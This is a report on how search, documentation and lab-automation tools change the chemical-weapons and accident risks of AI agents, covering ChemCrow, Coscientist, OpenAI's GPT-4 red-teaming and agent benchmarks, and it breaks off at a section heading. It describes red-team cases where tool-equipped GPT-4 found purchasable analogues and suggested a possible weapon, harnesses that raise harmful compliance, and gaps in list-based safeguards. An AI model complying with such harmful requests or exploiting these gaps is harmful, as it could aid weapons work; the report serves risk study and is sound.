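# How search, documentation and laboratory tools change the chemical risks of AI agents

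## What tools add to a language model, and what counts as hazardous chemistry

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to continue a piece of writing one fragment at a time. It answers a chemistry question using what it learned in training and the words of the question. It cannot check a journal, run a calculation in other software or move a pipette. A model with these limits is called a standalone model.

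Since 2023, chemists have been connecting language models to tools, which are outside programs and machines such as search engines, databases, chemistry software and the control programs of laboratory robots. In *A Review of Large Language Models and Autonomous Agents in Chemistry*, Ramos, Collison and White (2024) call a language model with a set of these tools an agent. Their examples include agents that gather papers, plan syntheses and run automated laboratories. An agent works in a loop, choosing an action, getting the result and then choosing the next action until the job is done.

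The agent harness is the instructions and software that give the model its tools, context and repeated steps. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, stress that a harness can leave the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) unchanged and still alter what information reaches the model, which actions it can take and in what order. Two products can therefore run the same model and behave quite differently. *SciWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark built on real scientific workflows, compared four models under two harnesses, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and found neither harness consistently better. One model, Seed2.1 Pro, scored higher with Codex in biology and in chemistry and materials, and higher with Claude Code in physics. On that evidence, a model's score means little unless the harness is reported too, and there is no obvious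 reason why safety scores should be different.

### The agent loop

*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (Ren, Xie and colleagues, 2025) breaks a scientific agent into four parts: a planner that divides the job into smaller tasks, a memory, an action space (everything the agent can do) and a verifier that checks results. In most systems, a language model does the planning.

A harmless example shows how the parts work together. Suppose a student wants to know how much blue food dye a sports drink contains. The agent has a search engine, a statistics program and the manual for a plate reader, an instrument that shines light through small samples and records how much they absorb. The agent can also control the plate reader, which a technician has loaded with the drink and several dye solutions of known strength.

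The agent first plans to find out which colour of light the dye absorbs, measure the known solutions, measure the drink, and compare the results. The model then calls a tool by writing a short piece of text in an agreed format, with the name of the search engine and a query. The harness recognises the format, runs the search and pastes the results into the model's context, which is the text the model takes into account when it writes what comes next. The context now includes the fact that the dye absorbs most strongly at a wavelength near 630 nanometres, and the agent moves to the next item in its plan.

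Suppose the agent sends the plate reader a command with the wavelength in the wrong place. The instrument returns an error message, which goes into the context like everything else. The agent looks up the correct form in the manual, sends the corrected command and gets its readings. The statistics program fits a line to the readings from the known solutions and uses it to calculate the drink's dye content. If the reading for one of the known solutions lies far from the line, the agent measures that solution again. When the check passes, the loop ends and the student gets the drink's dye content.

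A standalone model could have written the same wrong command, but it would not have received the error message, and the student would have had to work out why nothing happened. *Molecular LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents in molecular science, identifies the key change as the model's ability to select actions and interpret observations, where it used to stop after one prediction. The survey also warns that a mistake in a line of text can now lead to an invalid calculation or affect a physical experiment.

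Li and colleagues sort agents by the outermost loop they close without a person stepping in. The lowest level is fixed workflows, and the next is agents that revise a plan based on computed results. The dye example would fall in the level after that, where agents run physical experiments and use the measurements. Agents at the top level set their own research agenda, and none of the 58 papers in the survey met that standard.

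### What each kind of tool supplies

The model inside Coscientist, a 2023 chemistry agent, had four commands: search the web, run code, read documentation and start an experiment. These are a good guide to what tools generally do for chemistry.

Web search supplies current and obscure facts that a language model may lack, because its training ends on some date and it learns little or nothing of facts that appear in only a handful of documents. Retrieval, which means fetching outside text and placing it in the context before the model answers, largely solves both problems, provided that the page is right. Specialist databases are more reliable than ordinary web pages. Li and colleagues note that molecular databases keep identifiers, units, curation history and the origin of each value, all of which a web page may leave out.

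Documentation retrieval does the same with technical manuals, mainly those for controlling equipment. Laboratory machines accept commands only in one exact form, which general chemical knowledge does not help a model produce, and a command that is nearly right usually does nothing. Li and colleagues trace many agent failures to the model picking the correct tool but giving it an input the tool cannot use.

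Chemistry software can do calculations for a language model and check its output. Models usually handle molecules as strings of characters, and they can easily write a string that corresponds to no possible molecule. A standard toolkit will reject such a string. Other programs predict properties such as toxicity. Li and colleagues advise treating these predictions as signals for a decision and not as the truth, because they depend on the data behind them. Toxicity prediction also has both legitimate and harmful uses (it is "dual-use"), since a drug designer can use it to rule out toxic molecules and someone intending harm could use it to look for them.

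Automation carries out the physical work. It includes robots in a chemist's own building and cloud laboratories, where customers operate automated equipment by submitting instructions remotely. Li and colleagues observe that a failed computation wastes time, while a failed laboratory action can waste material, damage instruments or create unsafe conditions.

Tools probably make language models better at chemistry on the whole, but each combination of model, tools and task needs its own test. *Materials Informatics Across the Length Scales* (2026) says that chemistry toolkits improve accuracy and reliability "dramatically" over a standalone model. Developers of ChemCrow, one of the best-known chemistry agents, co-wrote it and have a stake in the claim. Li and colleagues are more cautious, citing work in which tools helped with some chemistry problems and hurt with others. The *SciWorkBench*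 results fit this view better.

### Hazardous chemistry, and what it takes besides information

In this report, hazardous chemistry means chemical weapons, explosives, controlled drugs and dangerous accidents. The boundaries are not sharp. For example, the treaty on chemical weapons considers the purpose for which someone holds a toxic chemical as well as the chemical itself. Accidents differ from the other three because nobody has to intend any harm. A student who trusts a wrong instruction can start a fire or release a toxic gas. Similarly, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by a working group of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty, says that misuse can come from lack of awareness, limited expertise or too much faith in automated output, as well as from malice.

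In the deliberate cases, knowing the method is not enough. Zarka (2026), in *Revolution or Evolution*, writes that nuclear, biological and chemical weapons have traditionally relied on physical materials and equipment, specialised facilities and human expertise. The European Leadership Network's *The potential terrorist use of large language models* gives a similar list of obstacles for terrorist groups and singles out their members' limited technical expertise. Written instructions do not supply regulated materials or a place to work with them, and they tend to leave out what an experienced chemist does without thinking, such as noticing early that something is going wrong.

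The last ingredient is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people usually gain by doing the work. Its importance is disputed. An article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, writing about biological weapons, argues that past programmes struggled mainly to build up tacit knowledge and integrate the parts of a project, and much less to get access to technology. According to the article, each new technology since the 1980s has prompted warnings that it would remove the need for skill. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) consider tacit knowledge a weaker barrier. Their evidence includes a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive, and they argue that language models can put the elements of success in such projects into words.

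The Norwegian case shows that a determined person can get past the barrier, but it is little evidence of how many people try and fail, because failed attempts attract fewer case studies. He succeeded before today's kind of chatbot existed, so he did not need a model. The barrier may nonetheless be getting lower. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that models can now supply some kinds of tacit knowledge, and cites a study in which one of OpenAI's models outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. That study covered virology rather than chemistry, and doing well on a troubleshooting test is some way short of completing laboratory work.

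Different tools help meet different requirements. Search and documentation add information, while automation can replace some manual skill and give access to equipment. None of the tools listed makes it legal to buy a regulated material.

### Ability, refusal and detection

Tools can affect what a model is able to do, whether it agrees to do it, and whether anyone notices. These effects can move in opposite directions, which is easy to miss when they are all described as "AI makes it easier".

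Ability is the simplest of them. The agent could look up a missing fact, correct a command after an error and check a structure in a harmful project just as it did in the dye example, within the limits of its tools and the user's circumstances.

A model may refuse a request, which means it declines to help. Refusal is a safeguard, a measure meant to stop misuse, and developers train models to do it. Ramos and colleagues describe the usual sequence, in which developers take a model that has learned from general text, train it on instructions paired with preferred responses, and then reward the outputs that people prefer. This training gives the model a habit of reacting to the text in its context, but it may well leave in place any hazardous knowledge the model has.

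A harness changes the text in the model's context, which can change whether the model refuses. The same request may arrive under different instructions, beside retrieved pages, or in pieces spread over several steps. Lee and colleagues found that some harnesses raised harmful compliance (substantive help with a request that the model should refuse), while others lowered it or left it unchanged. Search can also make refusal more likely. A model that does not recognise an obscure chemical name has no reason to refuse a request about it, but a search may return a page that identifies the substance as a weapon.

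A response that isn't a refusal can still be empty, evasive or wrong, so treating every non-refusal as help overstates how much help a model gives. Lee and colleagues make this point and also warn that if technical errors keep an agent from being harmful, better models will remove that protection.

Physical work leaves traces, such as unusual laboratory activity or attempts to obtain dual-use equipment, and GNET, the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, points out that authorities have established methods for finding them. A chatbot does not remove the physical constraints, but in GNET's account it moves early learning away from specialist literature and laboratory contacts and into conversation with a model. A colleague who would have wondered about the questions may therefore never hear them. The OPCW working group is also concerned that, at a later stage, laboratories that rely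 less on human expertise and take instructions remotely could alter the traditional signs of weapons-related work. It adds that such laboratories remain most common in advanced research settings.

Tools can also make misuse easier to detect. Every call to an online database or cloud laboratory passes through someone else's computer and can leave a record there, and the laboratory's staff can review an order before running it. The records help only if someone keeps and reads them.

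### Uplift, and why the baseline is the internet

Uplift is how much better a person does with an AI system than with the resources they would otherwise have. A detailed, correct and alarming answer gives no uplift if the person could have found the same information in an afternoon with a search engine. In *A Framework to Evaluate the Risks of LLMs for Assisting CBRN Production* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), Stewart (2024) made it one of his main tests whether the model has a distinct and new role or repackages what is already online. He judged that help with outlining a production process mostly failed this test, since books and the web probably cover it already. But he was writing about the models of early 2024, and he named retrieval of specialist data as one of the developments that could reduce their limitations.

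Uplift studies compare how well people perform a task with and without an AI system. Bengio and colleagues give ordinary internet access as the relevant baseline for the control group. Without it, the system would get credit for information that people could have found on the web. They also write that models let novices find relevant information and put it in context faster than internet searches would, so the studies should measure speed as well as success.

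An agent with web search already includes much of the baseline, a search engine, which complicates the comparison. Comparing the agent with a standalone model measures what the tools add to the model, while comparing people who have the agent with people who have a search engine measures what the agent adds for them. The first effect can be large even when the second is small. For example, a model's score jumps if search lets it answer questions it used to get wrong, but a competent person with the same search engine may gain very little from the agent. Laboratory automation raises a similar difficulty, since some of the benefit may come from the robot, whether or not a model controls it.

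Direct measurement is hard for legal reasons too. A study in which volunteers tried to make a real chemical weapon could break national law or the treaty, so researchers use harmless stand-ins, such as synthesizing a pharmaceutical, and extrapolate from those. Bengio and colleagues add that chemical risks have been evaluated less than biological ones, and that evaluations generally look at individual tools rather than whole workflows. They decline to say whether the results overstate or understate the danger.

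Developers still base important decisions on the idea. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a comparison of company frameworks, Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons and OpenAI's "High" level both describe significant uplift to people with some technical training who are pursuing known weapons.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a standalone model complies with 2% of harmful chemistry requests and gets the chemistry right 30% of the time, while the same model with tools complies with 20% and gets it right 60% of the time.

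| Invented figures | Standalone model | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Complies with a harmful request | 2% | 20% |
| Gets the chemistry right | 30% | 60% |
| Harmful and correct, by multiplying | 0.6% | 12% |
| Harmful and correct, possible range | 0% to 2% | 0% to 20% |

The agent complies ten times as often and its answers are correct twice as often, so it gives a harmful and correct answer twenty times as often. A test of the chemistry alone would show only the doubling, and someone who looked only at the 80% of requests that the agent still does not help with might call it fairly safe.

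The example's compliance figures, 2% and 20%, are the ones Lee and colleagues measured for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on its own and inside a harness named ChemToolAgent. The accuracy figures are not measurements, because Lee and colleagues did not have experts assess whether the harmful answers were correct, leaving that to future work. Their closest result is on 50 graduate-level science questions, where GPT-5.2 scored 62% alone and 68% with ChemToolAgent, a difference of three questions. If accuracy in the example rose only in that proportion, from 30% to about 33%, the agent's figure would be 6.6% instead of 12%. That is still eleven times the standalone figure, and nearly all of the rise would come from higher compliance.

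Multiplying the two rates gives the exact figure only if the accuracy rate applies to the requests the agent complies with. It usually won't, because accuracy tests tend to use other questions. The agent may comply mostly with mild, well-documented requests and get almost all of them right, in which case the true figure is close to 20%. Or it may comply mainly when it fails to recognise the chemistry, and answer wrongly for the same reason, which would make the true figure lower. The last row of the table gives the full range of values consistent with the two rates alone.

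People can also ask more than once. Lee and colleagues reasonably count a request as successful if at least one of three attempts produced a harmful response, but someone with three different answers still has to know which to believe. An agent that checks its own work may make that choice easier, and a single accuracy rate would not measure this benefit.

Longer projects have many steps, and the steps depend on one another. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* handles this with an attack tree, a branching diagram of the ways in which a harmful project can proceed, and adds up the probability of each end point times the harm there:

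expected harm = Σ Pr(end point | what it depends on) × harm at that end point

The 12% would be one input to such a calculation, which would also need separate probabilities for getting the materials, having the skill and escaping notice. A correct answer that could already be found with a short search would hardly change the result.

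## GPT-4 with chemistry software: OpenAI's red-team exercise and ChemCrow

Chemistry software had raised dual-use worries before anyone connected it to a language model. The organisers of a Swiss government conference on chemical and biological threats asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American drug-discovery company, to give a talk on how someone could misuse its technology. The company had a program that invents molecules and scores them, rewarding useful effects in the body and penalising predicted toxicity. For the talk, Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and colleagues made the program reward toxicity instead. They reported in 2022, in an account that Ekins reproduces in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, that in under six hours the program produced 40,000 molecules that met their target score. These included known chemical warfare agents and new molecules predicted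 to be more toxic. The team withheld the details of the method, and the journal removed more. The study showed how easily people can redirect a drug-design program, but not whether the new molecules would work, because nobody made or tested them. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review, draws the same distinction. In *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design*, Margaret Kosal of Georgia Tech points out that a known agent is already difficult to make and handle safely, and that a new one is harder because nobody has studied its properties. Running the program also took specialists, but a language model that could operate such software for other people would reduce that need.

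### GPT-4 on its own

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a system card, a developer's report on a model's capabilities, risks and safeguards. More than 50 outside experts had red-teamed the model, deliberately attacking it to find its flaws. Some of them researched a set of questions about nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons using GPT-4 and ordinary search engines. The *GPT-4 System Card* reports that research took less time with GPT-4, in some cases several hours less without any loss of accuracy. OpenAI concluded that the main risk was that the model could quickly produce public but hard-to-find information and explain it in terms a non-expert would understand.

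Search engines are the right baseline, but the evidence is limited. OpenAI does not report the number of questions, the number of participants or the average time saved, and it does not separate chemistry from the other three fields. It expected the model to be most useful to people without scientific training, but it chose red teamers with research or experience in the areas they tested, who can quickly reject bad answers.

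OpenAI found that GPT-4's answers were often too vague to use, and that some were impractical or contained mistakes that could delay or ruin a weapons project. Longer answers had more errors, and requests for instructions with many steps were especially likely to produce vague or wrong answers. The wrong answers often looked persuasive, so a novice might lose more time following one than GPT-4 had saved them, but OpenAI did not test novices.

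OpenAI did not claim that GPT-4 was enough to make a weapon, since an attacker would still need equipment and materials. The red teamers assessed only what the model could do, not how likely anyone was to use it to make a weapon.

### GPT-4 with search and chemistry tools

One red teamer gave GPT-4 a different task, finding compounds similar to a given one that were sold in a commercial catalogue. This time the model had tools to search scientific papers and the web, look up molecules in a database, check whether a compound was for sale, and propose modified compounds. OpenAI reports that the red teamer used these tools to find alternatives that were available to buy.

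The exercise began with a leukaemia drug, which OpenAI describes as benign, in place of a dangerous compound. OpenAI states that someone could repeat the exercise to find alternatives to dangerous compounds. That is plausible, because none of the tools depends on what the molecule is for, but it is an extrapolation. The system card reports no run that began with a dangerous compound. Nobody checked whether the alternatives had the same effect in the body as the original, and molecules with similar structures can behave quite differently.

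The exercise is also evidence only of what the model was able to do. The run that OpenAI published used an early version of GPT-4 with minimal safety measures, and a model has no reason to refuse a request about a cancer drug. The run is therefore little evidence of how the public version would have responded to a harmful request if it had the same tools. OpenAI also did not report an attempt at the same job without tools, though a standalone model could not have searched a current catalogue.

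The red teamer then ordered one of the proposed compounds. The supplier asked for a university or laboratory address, but the package arrived at the red teamer's home. OpenAI could not tell whether the supplier knew that the buyer was a university researcher or had made a mistake. It took the episode as a sign that buying involves some friction, and said that more suppliers and countries would need investigating. One order is limited evidence, and a supplier might treat a compound of real concern more strictly.

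Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester and a member of the red team, told the Financial Times that he had got GPT-4 to suggest a possible chemical weapon (Murgia, 2023, *OpenAI’s red team*). He used plug-ins that gave the model access to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers. The model also found a place to make the weapon. White expected tools like this to make chemistry faster and more accurate for everyone, but also saw a "significant risk of people doing dangerous chemistry".

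This seems to conflict with the system card, in which OpenAI wrote that red teamers could not get the model to engineer new biochemical substances. The two accounts may describe different things. White had plug-ins, while the card's statement comes from a part that mostly concerns GPT-4 alone, and the red teamers worked with several versions of the model. "Suggest" is also a weaker word than "engineer". A chemist can judge a proposed structure plausible without knowing whether it would work, and Murgia does not report that anyone tried to find out. She reports that OpenAI used the red team's findings to retrain GPT-4 before releasing it. The red teamers she interviewed shared a worry about connecting language models to outside sources of knowledge, which retraining alone would not resolve.

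### ChemCrow and the experts who graded it

White also helped develop ChemCrow, an agent that combines GPT-4 with chemistry software. It had 17 tools in the 2023 preprint by Bran, Cox and colleagues, *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, and 18 in the version they published under the same title in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2024. The journal version adds a description of a tool for starting a synthesis on a robot.

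ChemCrow has general tools, such as web search, literature search, a programming environment and a way to ask the user a question. Its tools for single molecules convert names into the text codes that chemistry software reads, or look up prices and patents. Its reaction tools predict what a reaction will produce or plan how to make a compound. It also has safety tools. Coscientist, which another group built at about the same time, concentrated on cloud laboratories.

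ChemCrow planned the syntheses of an insect repellent and three known catalysts, and an IBM robot carried them out successfully. The robot's software often rejects a plan at first, for instance because a step has too little liquid, and a person normally has to fix the plan. ChemCrow read the error messages and revised the plan until the software accepted it.

Bran and colleagues note that anyone with access to the same tools could have used them one at a time, probably with the same result. Any uplift from GPT-4 therefore came from operating the tools. It chose the program, put the input into the right format and passed the output on to the next program. That is worth little to a computational chemist but could be worth a lot to someone who has never used such programs, at least until laboratory work begins. Bran and colleagues also warn in their preprint that non-experts may lack both the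 chemical judgement to evaluate ChemCrow's answers and the training to carry out experiments.

To find out how much the tools improved the answers, the developers gave 14 tasks to ChemCrow and to GPT-4 without tools. Four expert chemists then graded each answer on the correctness of the chemistry, the quality of the reasoning and how fully it completed the task. Bran and colleagues took some care to hide which system had written what. They shuffled the order of the answers and rewrote ChemCrow's output in the style of an ordinary chatbot. Ramos and colleagues put the resulting accuracy scores at 9.24 out of 10 for ChemCrow and 4.79 for GPT-4. (White is an author of that review as well.)

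The tasks covered planning syntheses, designing molecules and explaining chemical logic, and the chemists mostly preferred ChemCrow. GPT-4 won only on easier tasks, such as planning how to make paracetamol, where the goal was clear and its training data already contained everything it needed. For such well-known molecules, GPT-4 could give a fuller answer from memory, while ChemCrow was instructed to use its tools even when it did not need them. ChemCrow's advantage was greatest on unfamiliar targets. According to the journal version, the two systems reasoned about equally well, as expected, since the same model does the reasoning in both.

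Fourteen tasks is a small number, and the developers helped to choose them. Bran and colleagues mention bias in task selection as a limitation. The results also varied between runs. In the preprint, the developers gave ChemCrow one task five times. Its tools returned the correct products every time, but in two runs ChemCrow misread one of the structures and drew the wrong conclusion.

### Why a GPT-4 grader preferred the wrong answers

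The developers also had a separate copy of GPT-4 grade the answers, prompting it to act as a teacher marking students' work. It gave higher grades to the answers from GPT-4 without tools, which the human experts had found full of factual errors.

For one of the catalysts, for example, plain GPT-4 wrote a long plan with unnecessary steps that would not have produced the target. ChemCrow proposed a single step, which the experts rated highly. The GPT-4 grader gave the long plan the better mark because it was well organised and, in the grader's words, "demonstrates a deep understanding of organic synthesis". Bran and colleagues explain that a model that lacks the knowledge to answer a question also lacks the knowledge to mark the answers, so it judges them by how fluent and complete they look.

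The same problem can affect safety tests, because many of them use a language model to decide whether an answer is harmful. Such a grader could rate a polished but useless answer as a serious danger and miss a short, correct one. Today's graders are far stronger than the GPT-4 of 2023, so this failure may be rarer. But a test that uses a model as the grader needs some evidence that the model can assess the chemistry correctly. Without that evidence, the test should rely on experts, or on software that can verify the answers, to judge correctness.

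### Checking a molecule against a list

ChemCrow has three safety tools. The most important checks whether a compound is on the three schedules of the chemical weapons treaty or the export-control list of the Australia Group, an association of countries that coordinate such controls. Another checks whether the international hazard-labelling system classes the compound as explosive. The last writes a summary of the compound's hazards, and GPT-4 may fill gaps in the data if it makes clear that it has done so.

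When a user asks how to make a compound, ChemCrow runs the list check automatically and stops if it finds a match. In the journal version's example, a user asks for a compound similar to a controlled chemical, and ChemCrow stops with a warning that such proposals are illegal and unethical. The check would therefore catch a version of OpenAI's exercise that began with a listed substance. One clear advantage of a lookup over refusal training is that, once the software has identified the compound, the result does not depend on how alarming or innocent the request sounds.

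A list covers only what somebody has put on it. Governments draw up these lists for inspections and trade controls, and changing them takes negotiation. The treaty's schedules include some whole families of compounds, so they may already have covered some of the new molecules in the Urbina study, but not any outside those families. A program that looks only for exact matches can also miss a new member of a listed family. The schedules omit some ordinary industrial chemicals with a history as weapons because industry uses them in such large amounts. Lists of chemical weapons also don't cover illegal drugs or most of the ways a beginner can have an accident. A lookup doesn't check the user's purpose, so it would also stop a scientist working on a way to detect a listed agent.

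In the journal version, Bran and colleagues partly address the first of these gaps. If a compound is not on the lists, ChemCrow compares its structure with those of listed compounds and gives a warning if the similarity exceeds a set level. This extends the check to close relatives of listed compounds, but it will miss toxic molecules whose structures are unlike any on the lists. It will also flag harmless compounds, because a small change in structure can remove a compound's toxicity.

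A hypothetical example shows why such a tool would stop requests that fail the list check but only warn about those flagged by the similarity check. Suppose one request in a thousand concerns a dangerous compound that is on no list, and the similarity check catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of harmless requests. Out of 100,000 requests, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 4,995, so fewer than 2% of warnings would point to a real danger. A program that stopped at every warning would be nearly useless for drug research. A program that only warns leaves the decision to the user, which is adequate for preventing accidents but does not stop a user who intends harm.

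Safeguards like these also work only when people use the harness as its developers built it. That may be why the developers withheld part of it. Their public code contained ten of the tools and, according to the preprint, left out synthesis planning and reaction execution because of the hazard.

ChemCrow's developers seem to have become less worried about its dangers between the two versions of their paper. In 2023 Bran and colleagues wrote of a "significant risk of misuse". A year later they argued that ChemCrow's risks were similar to those of using the individual open-source tools, so extensive safeguards were not essential for now. That argument is hard to reconcile with their claim, in the same paper, that ChemCrow lowers barriers for non-experts. If the agent lets people use software they could not have operated themselves, it increases what they can do with the tools, for harmful purposes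 as well as good ones, by an amount that depends on how well it works.

### When tools help and when they get in the way

ChemCrow's 14 tasks were too few to answer that, and most of them involved making compounds, where chemistry software has the most to offer. Yu, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *ChemToolAgent*, ran a broader test. They rebuilt ChemCrow with 29 tools, 16 of them new, and compared the resulting agent with its underlying models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working alone. One set of problems consisted of specialised tasks on molecules and reactions, with 50 examples of each of 14 types. The other set was exam questions. (This is the harness that Lee and colleagues later used in their tests of refusal.)

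| Percentage correct, from Yu and colleagues | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with tools | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a molecule from its text code | 0 | 70 | 2 | 70 |
| Predicting a drug's side effects | 44 | 70 | 62 | 68 |
| Predicting the product of a reaction | 12 | 78 | 22 | 80 |
| Working backwards from a compound to its starting materials | 0 | 42 | 0 | 42 |
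| School and college exam questions | 80.5 | 71.0 | 76.7 | 70.0 |
| College calculation questions | 60.7 | 60.1 | 60.7 | 65.9 |
| Graduate-level questions | 40.5 | 33.8 | 52.3 | 45.9 |

Tools produced large gains on specialised tasks. They raised both models' scores from 0 to 21 out of 50 on working backwards from a compound to its starting materials. They mostly lowered scores on exam questions, but by a smaller margin. With tools, GPT-4o correctly answered about seven fewer of the 70 school and college questions and about six fewer of the 93 graduate-level ones, while Claude improved on the calculation questions. The evidence that tools help with specialised work is therefore much firmer than the evidence that they hurt performance elsewhere.

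Yu and colleagues then had a chemist and two doctoral students review the mistakes the GPT-4o version of the agent had made. On the specialised tasks, over 99% of the errors came from the tools. The agent had nearly always picked the right program and used it properly, but the program, often a neural network with imperfect accuracy, had returned a wrong answer. On the school and college questions, over 90% were errors of reasoning. The agent usually had the right general method but misapplied a fact, overlooked information it already had, or chose the wrong option after a correct analysis.

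Yu and colleagues suspect that tools make a model reason worse because it has to do too many jobs at once. It must understand the question, choose a tool, interpret the output and keep track of the original problem as the context grows. They also suspect that tool output can contradict what the model correctly knows. They did not test either explanation. The agents should have ignored the tools when they offered no advantage and answered as the plain model would have, but they did not.

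These results are more consistent with the ChemCrow comparison than the headlines suggest, because the experts who preferred ChemCrow had mostly judged it on the kind of work where tools help. In Yu and colleagues' test, ChemCrow running on GPT-4o predicted 72% of reaction products correctly, compared with 12% for GPT-4o alone, but it scored only 43.3% on the school and college questions, compared with 80.5% for GPT-4o alone.

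The specialised tasks are the worrying ones for misuse because they include planning how to make a compound. Most of the agent's ability at these tasks comes from the software. An expert could get that ability by running the same programs directly, and better software would improve the agent even if the language model stayed the same. A harmful project would also involve much ordinary chemical reasoning, such as working out why an experiment failed. The agents of 2024 were no better at this than a plain chatbot, and were often worse.

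### Chemistry agents in 2026

GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are now old, and newer models may no longer do worse with tools. In Lee and colleagues' small test on science questions, GPT-5.2 did slightly better inside ChemToolAgent than alone. *Crucible* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and more recent test. It notes that the strongest models already outscore expert chemists, on average, on written question sets. Its benchmark, Crucible Bench, instead measures whether agents can do chemists' work.

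Crucible has 1,078 tasks, which cover designing molecules, planning and carrying out syntheses, simulating properties and interpreting measurements. An agent has 75 specialised tools and can make between 10 and 100 tool calls, depending on the task. The laboratory tasks use robot simulators or published measurements, so the agent never handles real chemicals. By Liu and colleagues' count, nine other benchmarks that require scientific agents to act each cover at most two of Crucible's six areas.

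The best of 14 models, GLM-5.3, scored 0.545 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most tasks give 1 for an acceptable result and 0 for anything else, so this model succeeded on roughly half of them. Liu and colleagues used fixed programs to grade the results because language-model graders have biases, which the ChemCrow developers had encountered three years earlier.

Agents often ran their tools successfully but still submitted chemically invalid results. When the plate reader in the food-dye example rejected a bad command, the agent could correct it. Much chemistry software gives less feedback. If an agent sets up a calculation for the wrong electronic state of a molecule, the program can finish without an error message and return a believable energy. The agent or its user has to know enough chemistry to suspect the result.

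Synthesis planning was one of the two hardest areas, but the agents' real ability is probably higher than their score. In the main planning task, an agent may propose up to ten ways of making a compound, and it gets credit only if one of them matches the published route. A different route that would work in a laboratory counts as a failure. Nobody can know how much higher the agents' ability is without trying the other routes.

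The other hard area was optimisation, in which an agent has a limited number of experiments to find the conditions that give the most product. After each choice it receives a measured result and decides what to try next. This is the part of the benchmark closest to the trial and error that makes a method work in practice. The score compares the agent with random guessing:

score = (agent's best yield − expected best yield from random choices) / (highest possible yield − expected best yield from random choices)

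Suppose random choices have an expected yield of 60% and the best possible yield is 90%. An agent that reached 75% would score 0.5, and one that reached 60% or less would score 0. Even a respectable yield can score 0 if random choices would be expected to do as well.

The benchmark probably understates what the best agents can do. The 14 models include several from DeepSeek and Qwen and two GPT-oss models from OpenAI, but no GPT-6, Claude or Gemini model. Liu and colleagues also found that stronger models gain more from tools, so the missing models might benefit more than those tested. An overall score can also hide a particular strength. The model that did best at optimisation ranked twelfth overall, so anyone using the overall ranking to choose models for closer safety checks would have put it near the bottom of the list.

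## Coscientist: web search, equipment manuals and a laboratory robot

Crucible's agents worked with simulated robots, but a group at Carnegie Mellon University had given GPT-4 control of a real one in 2023. The group's leader, the chemist Gabe Gomes, says in Scientific American's *The chemist who taught AI to run the lab* that the project began because he doubted his fellow chemists would use the cloud laboratory the university was building. It would have $50 million of equipment, which researchers would have to control by writing code. When OpenAI released GPT-4, he realised that chemists could give instructions in ordinary English and let the model write the code.

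Four weeks after the release, *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes, 2023) described a working system. *Nature* published a longer study that December, with a fourth author from Emerald Cloud Lab, a commercial cloud laboratory. By then the group had named the system Coscientist. *CMU-Designed Artificially Intelligent Coscientist Automates Scientific Discovery* (Duffy, 2023) lists the six abilities that the *Nature* version demonstrates: planning how to make known compounds, searching equipment manuals, running commands in a cloud laboratory, controlling a liquid-handling robot, combining several instruments and data sources, and looking for better reaction conditions in existing data.

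The group also gave the agent 11 harmful requests. The results are hard to interpret without knowing what each tool did on harmless tasks.

### One planner and four commands

Coscientist's main part is a planner, GPT-4 with instructions that describe four commands: search the web, run code, read documentation and start an experiment. A separate module carries out each command.

The planner sends searches to a second language model, which turns each request into search queries, gets the first ten Google results with any PDFs removed, opens web pages and writes an answer. Boiko and colleagues suggest using the older GPT-3.5 for this because it was faster and the quality was about the same. The planner therefore receives another model's summary instead of the pages. If a page identifies a substance as a weapon, that information reaches the planner only if the summary includes it.

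Coscientist runs code in a container, a sealed-off part of the computer where a faulty program can do little damage. This step uses no language model, and the program's output, including any error message, goes straight back to the planner. The experiment command works similarly, but sends the code to laboratory equipment. Coscientist can also write out the procedure for a person to follow by hand.

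The planner's instructions are to search the internet, calculate all the quantities and then perform the reaction. They also state that fully understanding a task takes at least ten steps on average. This is sensible for a chemist's assistant, but it makes research the normal first step for any request, so the agent will tend to start researching a harmful request before deciding whether to refuse it.

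### Synthesis plans with and without search

For the *Nature* study, the group had several language models plan how to make common substances, including aspirin, paracetamol and ibuprofen. Stoughton writes in *Meet 'Coscientist,' your AI lab partner*, an article for the US National Science Foundation, that each plan's score depended on whether the procedure would have produced the substance, how detailed the steps were, and other factors. Two versions of GPT could search Google. The Decoder's *Coscientist uses GPT-4 for automated chemistry lab experiments* lists GPT-3, Claude 1.3 and Falcon-40B-Instruct among the models the group compared with GPT-4's search module. GPT-4 with search earned some of the highest scores and was the only one to write an acceptable plan for ibuprofen.

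Search alone was evidently not enough, because the other version of GPT had it too and still failed on ibuprofen. The model also has to pick out the right facts and combine them. The scores are for written plans, and according to Chemistry World, this part of the work involved no laboratory experiments.

The preprint's records of individual runs show how search helped and where it fell short. For ibuprofen, the agent opened a page from a college's writing anthology and correctly identified the first step. It then stopped to request documentation, so the published run covers only part of the synthesis. Its plan for the sweetener aspartame left out a small part of the molecule, although the search module had given it a correct description. When it calculated quantities for aspirin, it assumed that all the starting material would turn into product, which rarely happens in real reactions.

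Boiko and colleagues suggest improving such plans by connecting the agent to a professional database of chemical reactions, which would give it better sources than the top Google results. The database would not have prevented the aspartame error, because the source was correct in that case.

### Finding the right page of a manual

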